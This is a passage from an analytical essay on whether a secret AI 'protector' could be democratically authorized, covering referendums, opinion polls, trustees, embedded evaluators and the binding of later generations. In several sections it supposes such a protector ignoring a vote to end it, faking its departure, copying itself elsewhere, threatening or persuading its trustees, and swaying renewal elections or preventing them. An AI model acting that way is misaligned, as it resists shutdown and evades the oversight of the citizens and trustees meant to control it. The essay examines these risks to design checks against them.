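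Members of such an assembly could understand a protector's design far better than most voters. But nobody else chose them, so their agreement does not count as anyone else's consent. They would be better suited to drafting and explaining a mandate than to granting it. The Irish sequence suggests a reasonable division of work, in which an assembly proposes the limits, the legislature turns them into law, and a referendum with a high threshold decides. Only the referendum gives actual consent from individual citizens, and only from those who vote yes or have agreed to accept the result.

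### Who could act for humanity

A national referendum could not authorize a protector to disable other countries' missiles. Voters can waive their own rights but not those of foreigners, just as I can't consent to a search of your house. A protector of all humanity would need everyone's permission, which no existing body can give on their behalf.

The United Nations General Assembly has 193 members with one vote each, so the vote of Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same weight as that of India, with more than 1.4 billion. General Assembly resolutions are mostly recommendations. The Security Council can bind states, but it has only 15 members, and any of the five permanent ones can veto a decision. A treaty binds only the states that ratify it, and some of those states have governments that have never faced a free election. In 2021 a Global Assembly of 100 people, chosen by lot from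 around the world, discussed the climate crisis. It showed that such a body can meet, but no government had to act on its conclusions.

A worldwide referendum would come closest to actual authorization. But somebody would have to decide who could vote, and a vote could not settle that question because holding one requires already having an answer. Many political theorists say that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, which for a protector of humanity includes children and people not yet born. Some governments would also forbid the vote or falsify it. The nearest practical substitute might be a treaty that many countries approve in their own referendums. The people of countries that refused would still not have authorized the protector, and a protector against global disasters could hardly avoid affecting them.

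### What people say about authorizing superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose president is Max Tegmark, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included five Nobel laureates, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the political commentator Steve Bannon, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. The statement does not specify which public has to approve, how anyone would measure its approval or how large a majority would be enough.

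The institute released a survey of 2,000 American adults at the same time. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) is the full report. Respondents read that "superhuman AI" means systems that significantly exceed the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks, and that supporters promise enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks. Thirty percent said that nobody should ever develop it, and 34 percent said that developers should go ahead only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe. Another 16 percent gave ambiguous answers, and 16 percent supported development through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

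The institute's own summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), emphasizes that only 5 percent wanted development "as quickly as possible". Tegmark concluded that 95 percent of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That overstates the result, because the 95 percent includes people who were undecided or content with business as usual. The more informative figure is the 64 percent who wanted a ban or proof of safety first.

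Pollsters have since asked about more specific proposals. *AI Principles* (2026) reports a February poll of 1,004 likely voters, and the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll of 1,007. In September, Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, as Common Dreams reported. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes the results of Bryson Gillette's survey of 1,000 registered voters later that month.

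| Poll | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Principles*, February | Prohibiting superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and control, "with strong public support" | 69% agree, 9% disagree, 24% not sure |
| *AI Principles*, February | Requiring democratic support for decisions about AI's role in society, instead of corporate or government decree | 66% agree, 10% disagree, 24% not sure |
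| AI Policy Institute, June | Companies not building AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
| Data for Progress, September | Pausing advanced AI temporarily and prohibiting superintelligence permanently | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Bryson Gillette, late September | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% oppose |

People tend to agree with a statement when they can only agree or disagree, and the first statement in the table combines several ideas. Still, the results lean in the same direction across different wordings, and they fit a broader distrust. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 74 percent of American adults have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, who might well be the people building a protector. On the pace of development, 30 percent wanted companies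 to stop developing powerful AI until somebody can evaluate its safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that about 8 in 10 adults think it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

Concealment would probably make a protector even less popular. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey of 5,154 American adults. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on matters such as loans, parole or priority for a medical procedure. About three quarters wanted employers and companies to disclose when AI evaluates workers or makes decisions about customers.

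None of these polls included a question about a hidden protector. Tegmark came closer with an online questionnaire, described in his *Superintelligence survey* (2017), about who should be in control and which of his twelve scenarios people preferred. Its 14,866 responses came from people who chose to take part, so they cannot represent the public. Nor does a poll authorize anything, since respondents report an opinion without intending to change anyone's rights. The national samples also all come from one country, which has about 4 percent of the world's population.

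The polls are more useful as a warning about which options a ballot offers. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between two policies, they preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63 percent to 17. But they preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban by 66 percent to 21. A government that wanted approval for a hidden protector could therefore ask voters to choose between that and no protection, and leave out the option of a visible one.

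## Checking, ending and renewing a secret mandate

Suppose a government also puts a visible protector on the ballot, and the hidden one still wins. The hidden protector's mandate is conditional, so after the vote citizens have to rely on that mandate without knowing whether anyone is using it.

### Who decides that the danger has come

Because a public trigger such as a nuclear war would reveal the protector, voters might choose one that only insiders can observe, such as a hostile AI spreading through the country's computers. Someone must then declare that the trigger has occurred. The engineers who built the protector are a poor choice for this role, since they may be eager to see it work.

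Even well-informed experts can disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed. The AI company Anthropic has set an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, saw a private version of the company's report and much other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. The public knows about this disagreement because METR could publish it.

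False alarms would be a serious problem because the danger is rare. Suppose the danger arises in one year out of 500, and a secret panel recognizes it 95 percent of the time but also raises a false alarm in 1 percent of ordinary years. In any year, the chance of a correct alarm is about 0.19 percent and that of a false one about 1 percent, so roughly five alarms in six would be false. Over a century of ordinary years, the panel would have a 63 percent chance of switching the protector on by mistake at least once.

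Requiring two panels to agree would help a great deal if they made their mistakes independently. About 95 percent of alarms would then be real, although the panels would miss one real emergency in ten instead of one in twenty. But two panels that read the same intelligence reports will often make the same mistake.

### Whether it is the protector people voted for

If voters are asked to approve a particular design, its engineers could publish a digital fingerprint of the software before the vote. The fingerprint is a short string of characters calculated from the code, and changing even one character of the code would almost certainly change the fingerprint. An inspector could later calculate the running system's fingerprint and compare it with the published one.

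A matching fingerprint would show that nobody had swapped the software, but not that the protector had the aims its designers promised, because a badly designed protector would also pass the check. A protector that learns by rewriting itself would stop matching even if nothing had gone wrong. The inspector also could not rule out a second, altered copy on another machine.

Somebody would therefore have to study how the protector behaves, preferably from early in its development. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the finished model is not enough. It cites an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test just before release could not have caught it.

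Developers cannot yet guarantee that AI systems will behave as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that many of the properties that help monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. A hidden protector would be especially hard to monitor, because it has to be good at concealing what it does.

### What withdrawal would mean

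A biobank donor who changes her mind can tell the bank to stop using her sample in new studies, or she can also ask it to destroy the sample and delete her data. Neither request affects studies already published.

Citizens could also tell a protector to stop acting, or to erase what it has collected about them. But if the protector had read a woman's letters and used them to predict how she votes, deleting the letters would leave the prediction. Deleting everything would also destroy the evidence of what it had done to her, so she might reasonably want it to hand its files to a court first. Some of its acts would be irreversible, such as arranging a death or changing an election.

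The donor can write to the biobank and get a reply. If she doubts the reply, an auditor can check the stored samples. Citizens have no direct way to contact a hidden protector. They could still send it a message by holding a referendum, which an agent that watches the whole country would surely notice, but they could not expect a reply.

The mandate would also have to specify what counts as an order to stop. If a newspaper poll were enough, an enemy could get rid of the protector by faking one. If the protector could judge whether a referendum was fair, it could reject an unwelcome result by deciding that someone manipulated the voters. A safer rule would let a court certify the result and require the protector to accept the certificate, even though courts make mistakes.

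### Three countries that look the same

Suppose 60 percent of citizens have voted to end the mandate, and a court has certified the result. Officials keep to their policy of never confirming or denying that there is a protector. As in the earlier example, the chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent a decade without a protector and 1 percent with one.

| What citizens can observe | No protector ever existed | The protector obeys and stops | The protector ignores the vote |
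|---|---|---|---|
| Official statements | No comment | No comment | No comment |
| Life the next morning | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Strange strokes of luck, such as failed missiles | As rare as before | Probably rarer than before | As common as before, unless it takes more care |
| Chance of a catastrophe each decade | 10% | 10% | 1%, unless it lets some happen |

The morning after the vote, nobody can tell these countries apart. The protector was already invisible, so citizens cannot see it leave.

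Waiting helps a citizen only a little in judging whether the protector has obeyed the vote. Suppose that on the day of the vote she thinks it equally likely that the protector will obey, that it will ignore the vote, and that it never existed. If fifty years pass without a catastrophe, she should raise her estimate that a protector is ignoring the vote from 33 percent to about 45 percent. If a catastrophe happens in the first decade, she should lower it to about 5 percent. The best evidence that the protector is gone would therefore be the sort of disaster people wanted it to prevent. Even then, she could not tell whether the protector had obeyed or had never existed, because the country is equally unprotected in both cases.

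Suppose instead that the mandate requires any protector to announce its departure when the public dismisses it. If nobody heard anything, either there had never been a protector or there was one that disobeyed. A disobedient protector could also announce its departure and stay. If it were superintelligent, it could probably imitate anything an honest protector might do to show that it was leaving.

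Citizens mainly need to know that no protector is running now, however, and they do not have to tell all three cases apart to know that. They would need a reliable statement from somebody with access to the machines, but it could leave out whether there had ever been a protector.

### When a mandate goes out of date

A mandate may also become outdated without anyone voting against it. *The ‘Expiry Problem’ of broad consent for biobank research* identifies four things that can change after a donor gives broad consent: researchers' methods, their purposes, the types of data they collect and the biobank's governance. A person who agreed to "genetic research" in 1990 could hardly have pictured a company reading her entire genome in a day, though the wording of her consent may still cover it.

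Ploug and Holm think their national meta-consent platform would solve this, because it would prompt people to review their choices.

Manson replies that the expiry problem counts against meta-consent too, because broad consent is one of the options it offers. If broad consent expires, people who chose it have to be asked again. Meta-consent then becomes more like dynamic consent, but arguably even more burdensome and costly.

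His point is a good argument against the view that choosing broad consent from a menu keeps it current. But asking people to review a choice every ten years is much less work than asking them about every study, so Ploug and Holm can accept that broad consent needs renewal and still avoid most of the requests.

All four kinds of change could affect a protector. Suppose voters allow it to read private messages to prevent terrorism. Thirty years later, many people wear devices that turn their unspoken thoughts into text. The protector might classify this text as private messages, and it might have come to treat angry political movements as early terrorism. It might also have redesigned itself twice, and the officials who were supposed to supervise it might have retired. Each step could look like a reasonable reading of the old mandate, although few of the original voters would have approved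 the result.

A biobank could write to its donors at this point, but a hidden protector cannot contact the people it protects, so its mandate needs another way to stay current.

### What the remedies cost in secrecy

There are at least four ways to check or limit a secret mandate after the vote, and a country could combine them.

| Remedy | What people learn | Cost in secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Informed trustees | A few people learn what the protector is doing | Any of them may talk |
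| Sealed records opened later | Everyone learns what it did decades ago | None until the records open, then a great deal |
| A fixed end date | Everyone knows when permission runs out | Almost none beyond the original ballot |
| Periodic public renewal | Everyone hears again that there may be a protector | The public can never forget the mandate |

Trustees know the secret and check the protector on the public's behalf. Even very discreet trustees are a risk to a secret that has to last. If each of twelve trustees has a one in a thousand chance of revealing it in any year, independently of the others, there is a 30 percent chance that at least one will reveal it within thirty years. If each has a one in a hundred chance, a leak in that time is almost certain.

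A smaller group would leak less, but it would be easier to deceive or bribe. Its members might become too fond of the protector, especially if they chose their own successors. A parliament could appoint them in public instead, provided it did so whether or not there was a protector to supervise.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have begun giving outsiders access to information that the public cannot see. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but some of the relevant information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

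Since October 2026, six METR staff have had Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessment team. According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic does not pay METR for this work, and METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but banks must admit their examiners, while Anthropic chose to admit METR. A company can refuse a voluntary check, and a month earlier Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute.

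The evaluators' right to publish has grown quickly. In June 2026, METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team before it could post an evaluation of the model GPT-5.6 Sol. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it, although Anthropic redacted nothing. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication under the new terms. It can require redactions in narrow categories set beforehand, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content.

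Even so, outsiders may have to take much on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, and added that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what they concealed.

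A British parliamentary committee then asked for the full text. In a letter of 4 December, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused, saying the missing material could help other AI developers move faster. She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that a reason not to publish something is no reason to withhold it from a committee that would read it in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. Trustees of a hidden protector could expect the same demand from elected politicians. Agreeing would let more people know the secret, but refusing would mean the public had to trust people whose evidence even its representatives could not see.

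OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for one of them:

- Transluce's staff get six weeks of access to a handful of models. They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides.
- OpenAI approves the staff members beforehand and may request redactions of non-public information.
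- Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete findings.
- Transluce can tell the public which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions.

Transluce points out that this is not comparable to the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The rule about internal models would be especially awkward for a protector's trustees, because a hidden protector is a model that nobody releases.

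Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that it declined. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits in public "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot.

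Critics think the assessors will still miss too much. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. But if an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before they have a substantive conversation. The assessors also cannot read the internal chat system. OpenAI answers that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. A trustee who could talk only to people the protector chose would be in a much worse position, since the protector could coach them.

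More access would not solve every problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI might try to escape human control. Bank examiners can check loans against existing rules, but AI evaluators are still working out what their rules should be. Cotra thinks nobody can develop good safety standards by relying on judgments that others can't examine. If only a dozen trustees saw the evidence about a protector, other scientists could not find the trustees' mistakes.

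### A statement that trustees could publish

A right to complain in public works for Transluce because everyone knows that OpenAI has models. If a hidden protector's trustees announced that it had refused them access to a machine, they would reveal that the protector existed.

The trustees could avoid this by publishing the same sentence every January: "If there is a protector, it has kept to its mandate." The sentence is true even if there is no protector, so publishing it would not reveal whether one exists. If the protector broke its mandate, the trustees would withhold the sentence, and its absence would alert readers to the breach. The protector's existence would then be revealed only after it had lost its claim to secrecy.

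After a vote to end the mandate, the trustees would publish a different sentence: "No protector is running." They could truthfully publish it if the protector had obeyed the vote or had never existed, but not if it had ignored the vote. This would give citizens evidence that no protector was still running, which they lacked in the example of the three countries.

The trustees would have to be honest and right. They could see that a particular data centre had shut down, but a superintelligence might have copied itself elsewhere. It might also threaten them, or persuade them that the country would be safer if they published the usual sentence once more. Giving any seven of the twelve the power to shut the protector down would make them harder to ignore, so long as the shutdown worked. They could also make mistakes that no later vote would correct unless somebody eventually saw their files.

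### Records for later readers

The trustees could write down what the protector did and seal the record for fifty years. Governments already do something similar. The United States automatically declassifies most records of historical value after 25 years, with exceptions for matters such as the identity of spies. MI6, however, keeps its archive closed.

To stop anyone from secretly rewriting the record, the trustees could publish its digital fingerprint each year. They would have to do this even if there was no protector and the record was empty, and they would have to add random text to the record first so that nobody could recognize the fingerprint of an empty file. When the record was opened, readers could check that it was the original, but not that the trustees had written the truth.

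The Dutch review committees publish judgments on euthanasia soon enough for people to rewrite their directives. A record that opens after fifty years would come too late for many of those it concerns, but it would let their children judge the protector and decide what to do next. It might also make the trustees more careful, since people can care about their reputations after death, though there is no obvious reason to expect the same of the protector.

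Opening the record would damage the secret even if it covered only the distant past, because people who learned that a protector had been running fifty years ago would suspect that it still was. An empty record would reassure them only about the period it covered. A country that wanted permanent concealment would therefore have to keep the record sealed forever.

### End dates and renewal

A secret mandate can have a fixed end date with very little loss of secrecy. If the ballot ends permission after ten years, everyone knows when it ends, but nobody learns whether there was a protector. The mandate also lapses if citizens do nothing, so they need not organize a campaign against something they cannot see.

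They would still need the trustees to tell them whether the protector had obeyed the date. A public date also helps enemies, since a general planning a coup could wait for the protector's last day. A country could address this danger by voting on renewal well before the old mandate ends and having the result take effect only then.

End dates have a mixed record in open politics. In the Patriot Act of 2001, the United States Congress set sixteen surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. It made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. One of the others let officials demand business records, and Congress renewed it in 2011. Two years later Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the government had been using it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The provision lapsed in 2020. The end date gave Congress a regular chance to object, but the public could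 not oppose the bulk collection in 2011 because it did not know about it.

Voters asked to renew a hidden protector's mandate would have the same problem. They would know the text of the mandate and whether the last ten years had been peaceful, but not what, if anything, the protector had done to keep the peace. The trustees' yearly sentence would help a little. Releasing records from earlier decades would help more, but it would give up much more secrecy.

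Renewal still deals with the expiry problem better than an end date alone, because voters can rewrite the mandate to account for new dangers and technology. They could decide, for example, that "private messages" does not include thoughts.

The rules would need an exception for emergencies. If the protector is meant to act when a coup cancels elections, the coup would also cancel the renewal vote, and the mandate would run out just when people needed it. The ballot could extend permission until voting is possible again, for no longer than a year or two. Without that limit, a protector could stay in place by preventing elections.

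The protector could also stay by winning the renewal votes. It would have more at stake in them than any party on the ballot, and it could secretly influence the campaign. A ban on interfering in elections would protect the vote only as well as the trustees could enforce it. The electorate would also change, and after enough renewals no voter would have taken part in the original decision.

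## Whether one generation can bind the next

If a country never renewed a hidden protector's mandate, its people would eventually live under an arrangement that only their ancestors had approved. In September 1789 Thomas Jefferson, then American minister in Paris, asked James Madison, who had helped write the new US Constitution, whether any law could bind later generations.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

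In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, Jefferson starts from a principle he considers self-evident, that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use property and enjoy what it produces without owning it. He argues that when a man dies, his land returns to society, and his heirs owe his creditors only what the law of the living requires. Otherwise a man could spend the income of his land for generations ahead, and the land would belong to the dead.

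Jefferson thinks the same is true of a whole society. He first imagines a generation whose members are all born on one day, come of age together at 21 and die together 34 years later. At 21 they could take on a debt lasting 34 years, but at 54 they could take on a debt lasting only one year, so the next generation would start with no debts.

Real generations overlap, so Jefferson looks for the point at which most of the adults who made a decision have died. Using a mortality table by the French naturalist Buffon, he calculates that half of the people over 21 at any given time will be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounds up to 19 years. He concludes that no nation can validly contract a debt lasting longer than that, and that every constitution and law also expires after 19 years, so enforcing one any longer is "an act of force, and not of right".

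He anticipates the reply that the living are free anyway, because they can repeal any law they dislike. He answers that repeal would be as good as expiry only if a majority could always get its way. But the people cannot all assemble, they are unequally represented, and factions and bribery corrupt the councils that would have to act. A law with a time limit ends even if these obstacles would have prevented its repeal.

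### Madison's reply

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (February 1790), Madison calls the idea a great one but doubts it, partly for practical reasons. A constitution that expired on a fixed date would lose the respect people give to old institutions, each revision would breed new factions, and the country might be left without a government. If ordinary laws expired, most property rights would expire too unless somebody renewed the laws in time, and property would lose value as the date approached.

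He also thinks Jefferson's principle is too simple. The living inherit the earth with the improvements the dead have made to it, and they owe something for those improvements. Some debts exist mainly for the sake of later people. A nation that borrows to repel an invasion spares its descendants the conquest, and it may need more than 19 years to repay the loan. Fairness requires only that the burdens people inherit do not exceed the benefits.

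A hidden protector resembles Madison's war debt. If it prevented a catastrophe that would have killed everyone, people born later would owe it their lives. They could weigh a war debt against what it bought, because a treasury records what it borrowed and everyone can see that the invaders are gone. But people who do not know about their protector cannot tell what it has given them or taken from them. Madison's argument also supports a duty to pay for a benefit, and that duty would not give the protector a right to read people's private communications.

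Madison's last argument concerns majority rule, which he thinks may bind a minority only because everyone has accepted it. People who come of age later have not, so either each of them must accept it expressly, or society must pass every law again unanimously as new members arrive, or their assent must be inferred from their silence. Madison sees no workable alternative to the last. Jefferson's scheme also depends on inferred assent, because someone who comes of age the day after a vote is bound for 19 years by a law they had no part in.

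### How quickly the voters become a minority

People now live much longer than they did in Buffon's table. If the same number of people were born each year, and everyone could vote at 18 and died at 80, adults would form 62 equal age groups. Only adults aged at least 18 + *t* could have taken part in a vote on a protector held *t* years ago, so their share of all adults would be (62 − *t*) / 62.

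The last column of the table assumes that everyone voted and that 60 percent of each age group approved.

| Years since the vote | Adults who could have voted | Adults who voted yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60% |
| 10 | 84% | 50% |
| 19 | 69% | 42% |
| 31 | 50% | 30% |
| 45 | 27% | 16% |
| 62 | 0% | 0% |

By the eleventh year, the people who approved the protector are a minority of adults, even if none of them has changed their mind. Jefferson's rule would end the mandate after 31 years in this population, because that is when half of the original voters have died. He calculated his figure of 19 years from the death rates of his time.

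His rule also gives odd results when death rates fall. If the protector helped everyone live to 120, its mandate would last 51 years. If nobody died, the mandate would never expire, even though new adults who had never agreed to it would keep arriving. So the deaths of the old voters cannot be the whole reason why new voters are not bound.

### Parents, ancestors and heirs

Locke argues in the *Second Treatise* that a man's promises bind the man himself, but that he "cannot, by any compact whatsoever, bind his children or posterity". Parents may govern children because children need looking after, and this power ends when the children can reason for themselves. A grown son is then as free as his father was, even if his father is still alive. Locke does let a father leave land on condition that his heir accept the government that protects it. The son can keep his freedom by refusing the land,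 but he has no way to refuse a protector that guards the whole country.

Edmund Burke took the opposite side in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790). He described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born, in which the living hold their institutions as tenants and have no right to wreck them. He relied on the English parliament of 1689, which had submitted itself and its "heirs and posterities for ever" to King William and Queen Mary.

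Thomas Paine replied in *Rights of Man* (1791) that the members of that parliament could bind themselves and the people who had elected them, but that governing from beyond the grave was "the most ridiculous and insolent of all tyrannies". He argued that courts still enforce old laws because the living could repeal them and have not, so that "the non-repealing passes for consent". Paine was much closer to Madison than to Jefferson on how old laws keep their force. All of them, however, were arguing about laws that anyone could look up.

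### Constitutions as self-binding

Unlike a constitutional provision, an ordinary American statute is not supposed to bind later majorities. Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, argue against the principle that "one legislature may not bind the legislative authority of its successors", but acknowledge that the Supreme Court treats it as an axiom. A protector's mandate meant to outlast the next election would normally have to go into the constitution.

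The usual defence of constitutions that resist change is that a people is binding itself, as Ulysses did. Jon Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) quotes Spinoza, who used the comparison to explain why kings tell their judges to ignore royal commands that break established law. Rothwell's *Ulysses Rebound* (2025) collects later versions. In 1871 the American senator John Potter Stockton called constitutions chains that men put on "in their sane moments", and the economist Friedrich Hayek compared a constitution to Peter sober binding Peter drunk.

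In 1979 Elster suggested that an electorate uses regular elections to protect itself against its own impulses. He later called this a mistake and wrote that "no electorate ever did anything of the kind". In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound* he credits the historian Jens Arup Seip, who told him, "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster finds that too stark, but closer to the truth than his earlier view. He adds that Ulysses constrained others as well as himself, by putting wax in the rowers' ears.

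Elster also came to doubt that constitutions can bind anyone. In *Parchment and Politics*, the legal scholar Daryl Levinson similarly asks what a political community has in place of Ulysses's ropes. A popular president might ignore a rule that gets in his way, and then only other living people can stop him. A superintelligent protector could enforce the rule instead. That would largely settle whether the founders can bind later people, but it would make it more urgent to ask whether they have the right to, because later people could no longer escape a bad rule by neglecting it.

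The philosopher Jeremy Waldron has made the best-known case against the comparison with Ulysses, which *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (Kis 2009) sets out and then tries to answer. Waldron argues that public panics are brief, so a compulsory delay would deal with them without permanent limits on the majority. When later voters reject the founders' choice, it is usually because the balance of opinion has shifted on questions of rights and justice, about which people disagree in good faith, and not because the voters have lost their reason. There is therefore no reason to treat the founders' majority as the true voice of the people and dismiss the present one as mad. Ulysses's crew also had exact orders, while judges have to interpret abstract principles, as a protector would have to interpret "protection".

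On Waldron's view, the founders' vote does not remove the problem, because an arrangement approved by popular vote can still be undemocratic, as when a referendum makes one man dictator for life. *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights* (González-Ricoy, 2013) defends the precommitment theory against this criticism and sets out conditions that constitutional rights must meet to count as democratic. Such a defence helps a hidden protector only if the protector's mandate meets similar conditions, and concealment makes that difficult.

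### Rules that later people can use

In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), Stephen Holmes asks how government by consent can be compatible with a constitution that settles matters before later generations can consent. He replies that some restrictions let people do more. As Kis explains the argument, a crowd cannot decide anything together until it has a procedure, and it can accomplish little if anyone who loses a vote can reopen that procedure. People who inherit a working parliament and rules for electing it can start governing at once.

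Holmes adds that founders may restrict their children to protect their grandchildren. A constitution that forbids slavery, for example, prevents the second generation from selling the third. The protector's supporters can use this argument, since people alive in 2070 could make a decision that leaves nobody alive in 2100.

Waldron answers that choosing a procedure is different from binding oneself, because a procedure does not rule out any particular decision. Kis disagrees, arguing that people have a reason to tie themselves to a procedure if it is more likely than another to produce good decisions, even if they are never drunk, frightened or bewitched. But he also requires whoever authorizes an agent to keep it under adequate control. In a self-governing community, this means the citizens must, in a phrase he takes from Ronald Dworkin, "rule their officials, in the final analysis". A hidden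 protector might be much better than parliament at preventing disasters and still not meet this requirement.

In *Freedom and Time* (2001), the legal scholar Jed Rubenfeld rejects the assumption behind most of these objections, that a people governs itself only when its government does what it wants now. He argues that a person is free partly because she can make a commitment and live up to it for years, and that someone who dropped every plan as soon as her mood changed would not be free. Rubenfeld thinks a people can keep commitments in the same way over generations. If he is right, the founders were not binding others, because Americans in 1789 and Americans today are one people keeping its own commitments.

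This is harder to apply to people who were never asked, such as the enslaved Americans of 1789. It also matters that a person who keeps a commitment knows what it is, because she can then ask whether it still deserves her loyalty, and she can give it up.

Rothwell instead denies that a commitment has to be self-chosen, arguing that whether someone is committed is often outside that person's control. This is plausible in family life, where a woman may owe her brother help although she did not choose to have a brother. Later citizens could perhaps inherit commitments similarly. But an inherited commitment would not by itself entitle a protector to intrude on their privacy, just as a sister's duty to help her brother does not entitle him to open her post.

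### Germany's eternity clause

Germany has tried to make parts of its constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, permanent. Under Article 79(3), no majority may amend the principle of human dignity, the basic principles of a democratic and social federal state, or the division of the country into states that take part in making its laws. Other constitutions similarly protect republican government or the secular character of the state.

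The drafters had in mind the Enabling Act of March 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws on its own, including laws that departed from the constitution. Parliament passed it by a two-thirds majority. Members voted under intimidation and Communists were shut out, but the vote still showed how a constitution's own amendment rules could help to destroy it.

The Basic Law rested on weak consent. A council of delegates wrote it, the Western Allies approved it, and every state parliament except Bavaria's ratified it. There was no referendum. Germans who were old enough to vote in 1949 are now at least 98, so by Jefferson's standard the law expired long ago.

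Yet the eternity clause is easier to defend than a hidden mandate. It mostly protects later generations' own power to vote, speak and go to court, which is what Holmes hoped a constitution would do. Every German can read it, and the judges who apply it publish their reasons and serve for limited terms. The clause may not even be permanent, since Article 146 provides that the Basic Law will cease to apply when the German people freely adopt a new constitution. Lawyers disagree, however, about whether a new constitution could abandon the protected principles.

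The eternity clause has already been tested in a case about secret protection by the state. In 1968 parliament amended the constitution to let the state, in matters of national security, tap people's telephones without telling them and replace court review with review by bodies that parliament appoints. In December 1970 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled by five votes to three that the amendment did not violate the clause. But the majority also held that officials must tell people afterwards that they were under surveillance, once doing so would no longer endanger its purpose.

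So even a permanent guarantee of dignity and democracy can allow considerable secrecy. But the majority accepted a public rule, with outsiders checking its use and many of the people affected eventually finding out. A protector that never told anyone would lack the last of these safeguards, and might lack all three.

### A mandate that later people do not know of

Suppose a country approves a hidden protector in 2040 and agrees that nobody will teach the next generations about the vote. By 2102 every voter has died, but the protector is still operating. Maja, who was born in 2090, has never heard of the vote.

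In dementia cases, philosophers dispute whether the patient is still the person who signed the directive, but Maja is clearly not one of the people who voted. Under Jefferson's rule, the mandate lapsed in 2071. Paine and Madison would let old laws bind her as long as she and her contemporaries leave them in place, but leaving a law in place can count as assent only if people know they could remove it. Jefferson complained that factions and bribery make repeal difficult, but for Maja repeal is impossible because she does not know the mandate exists.

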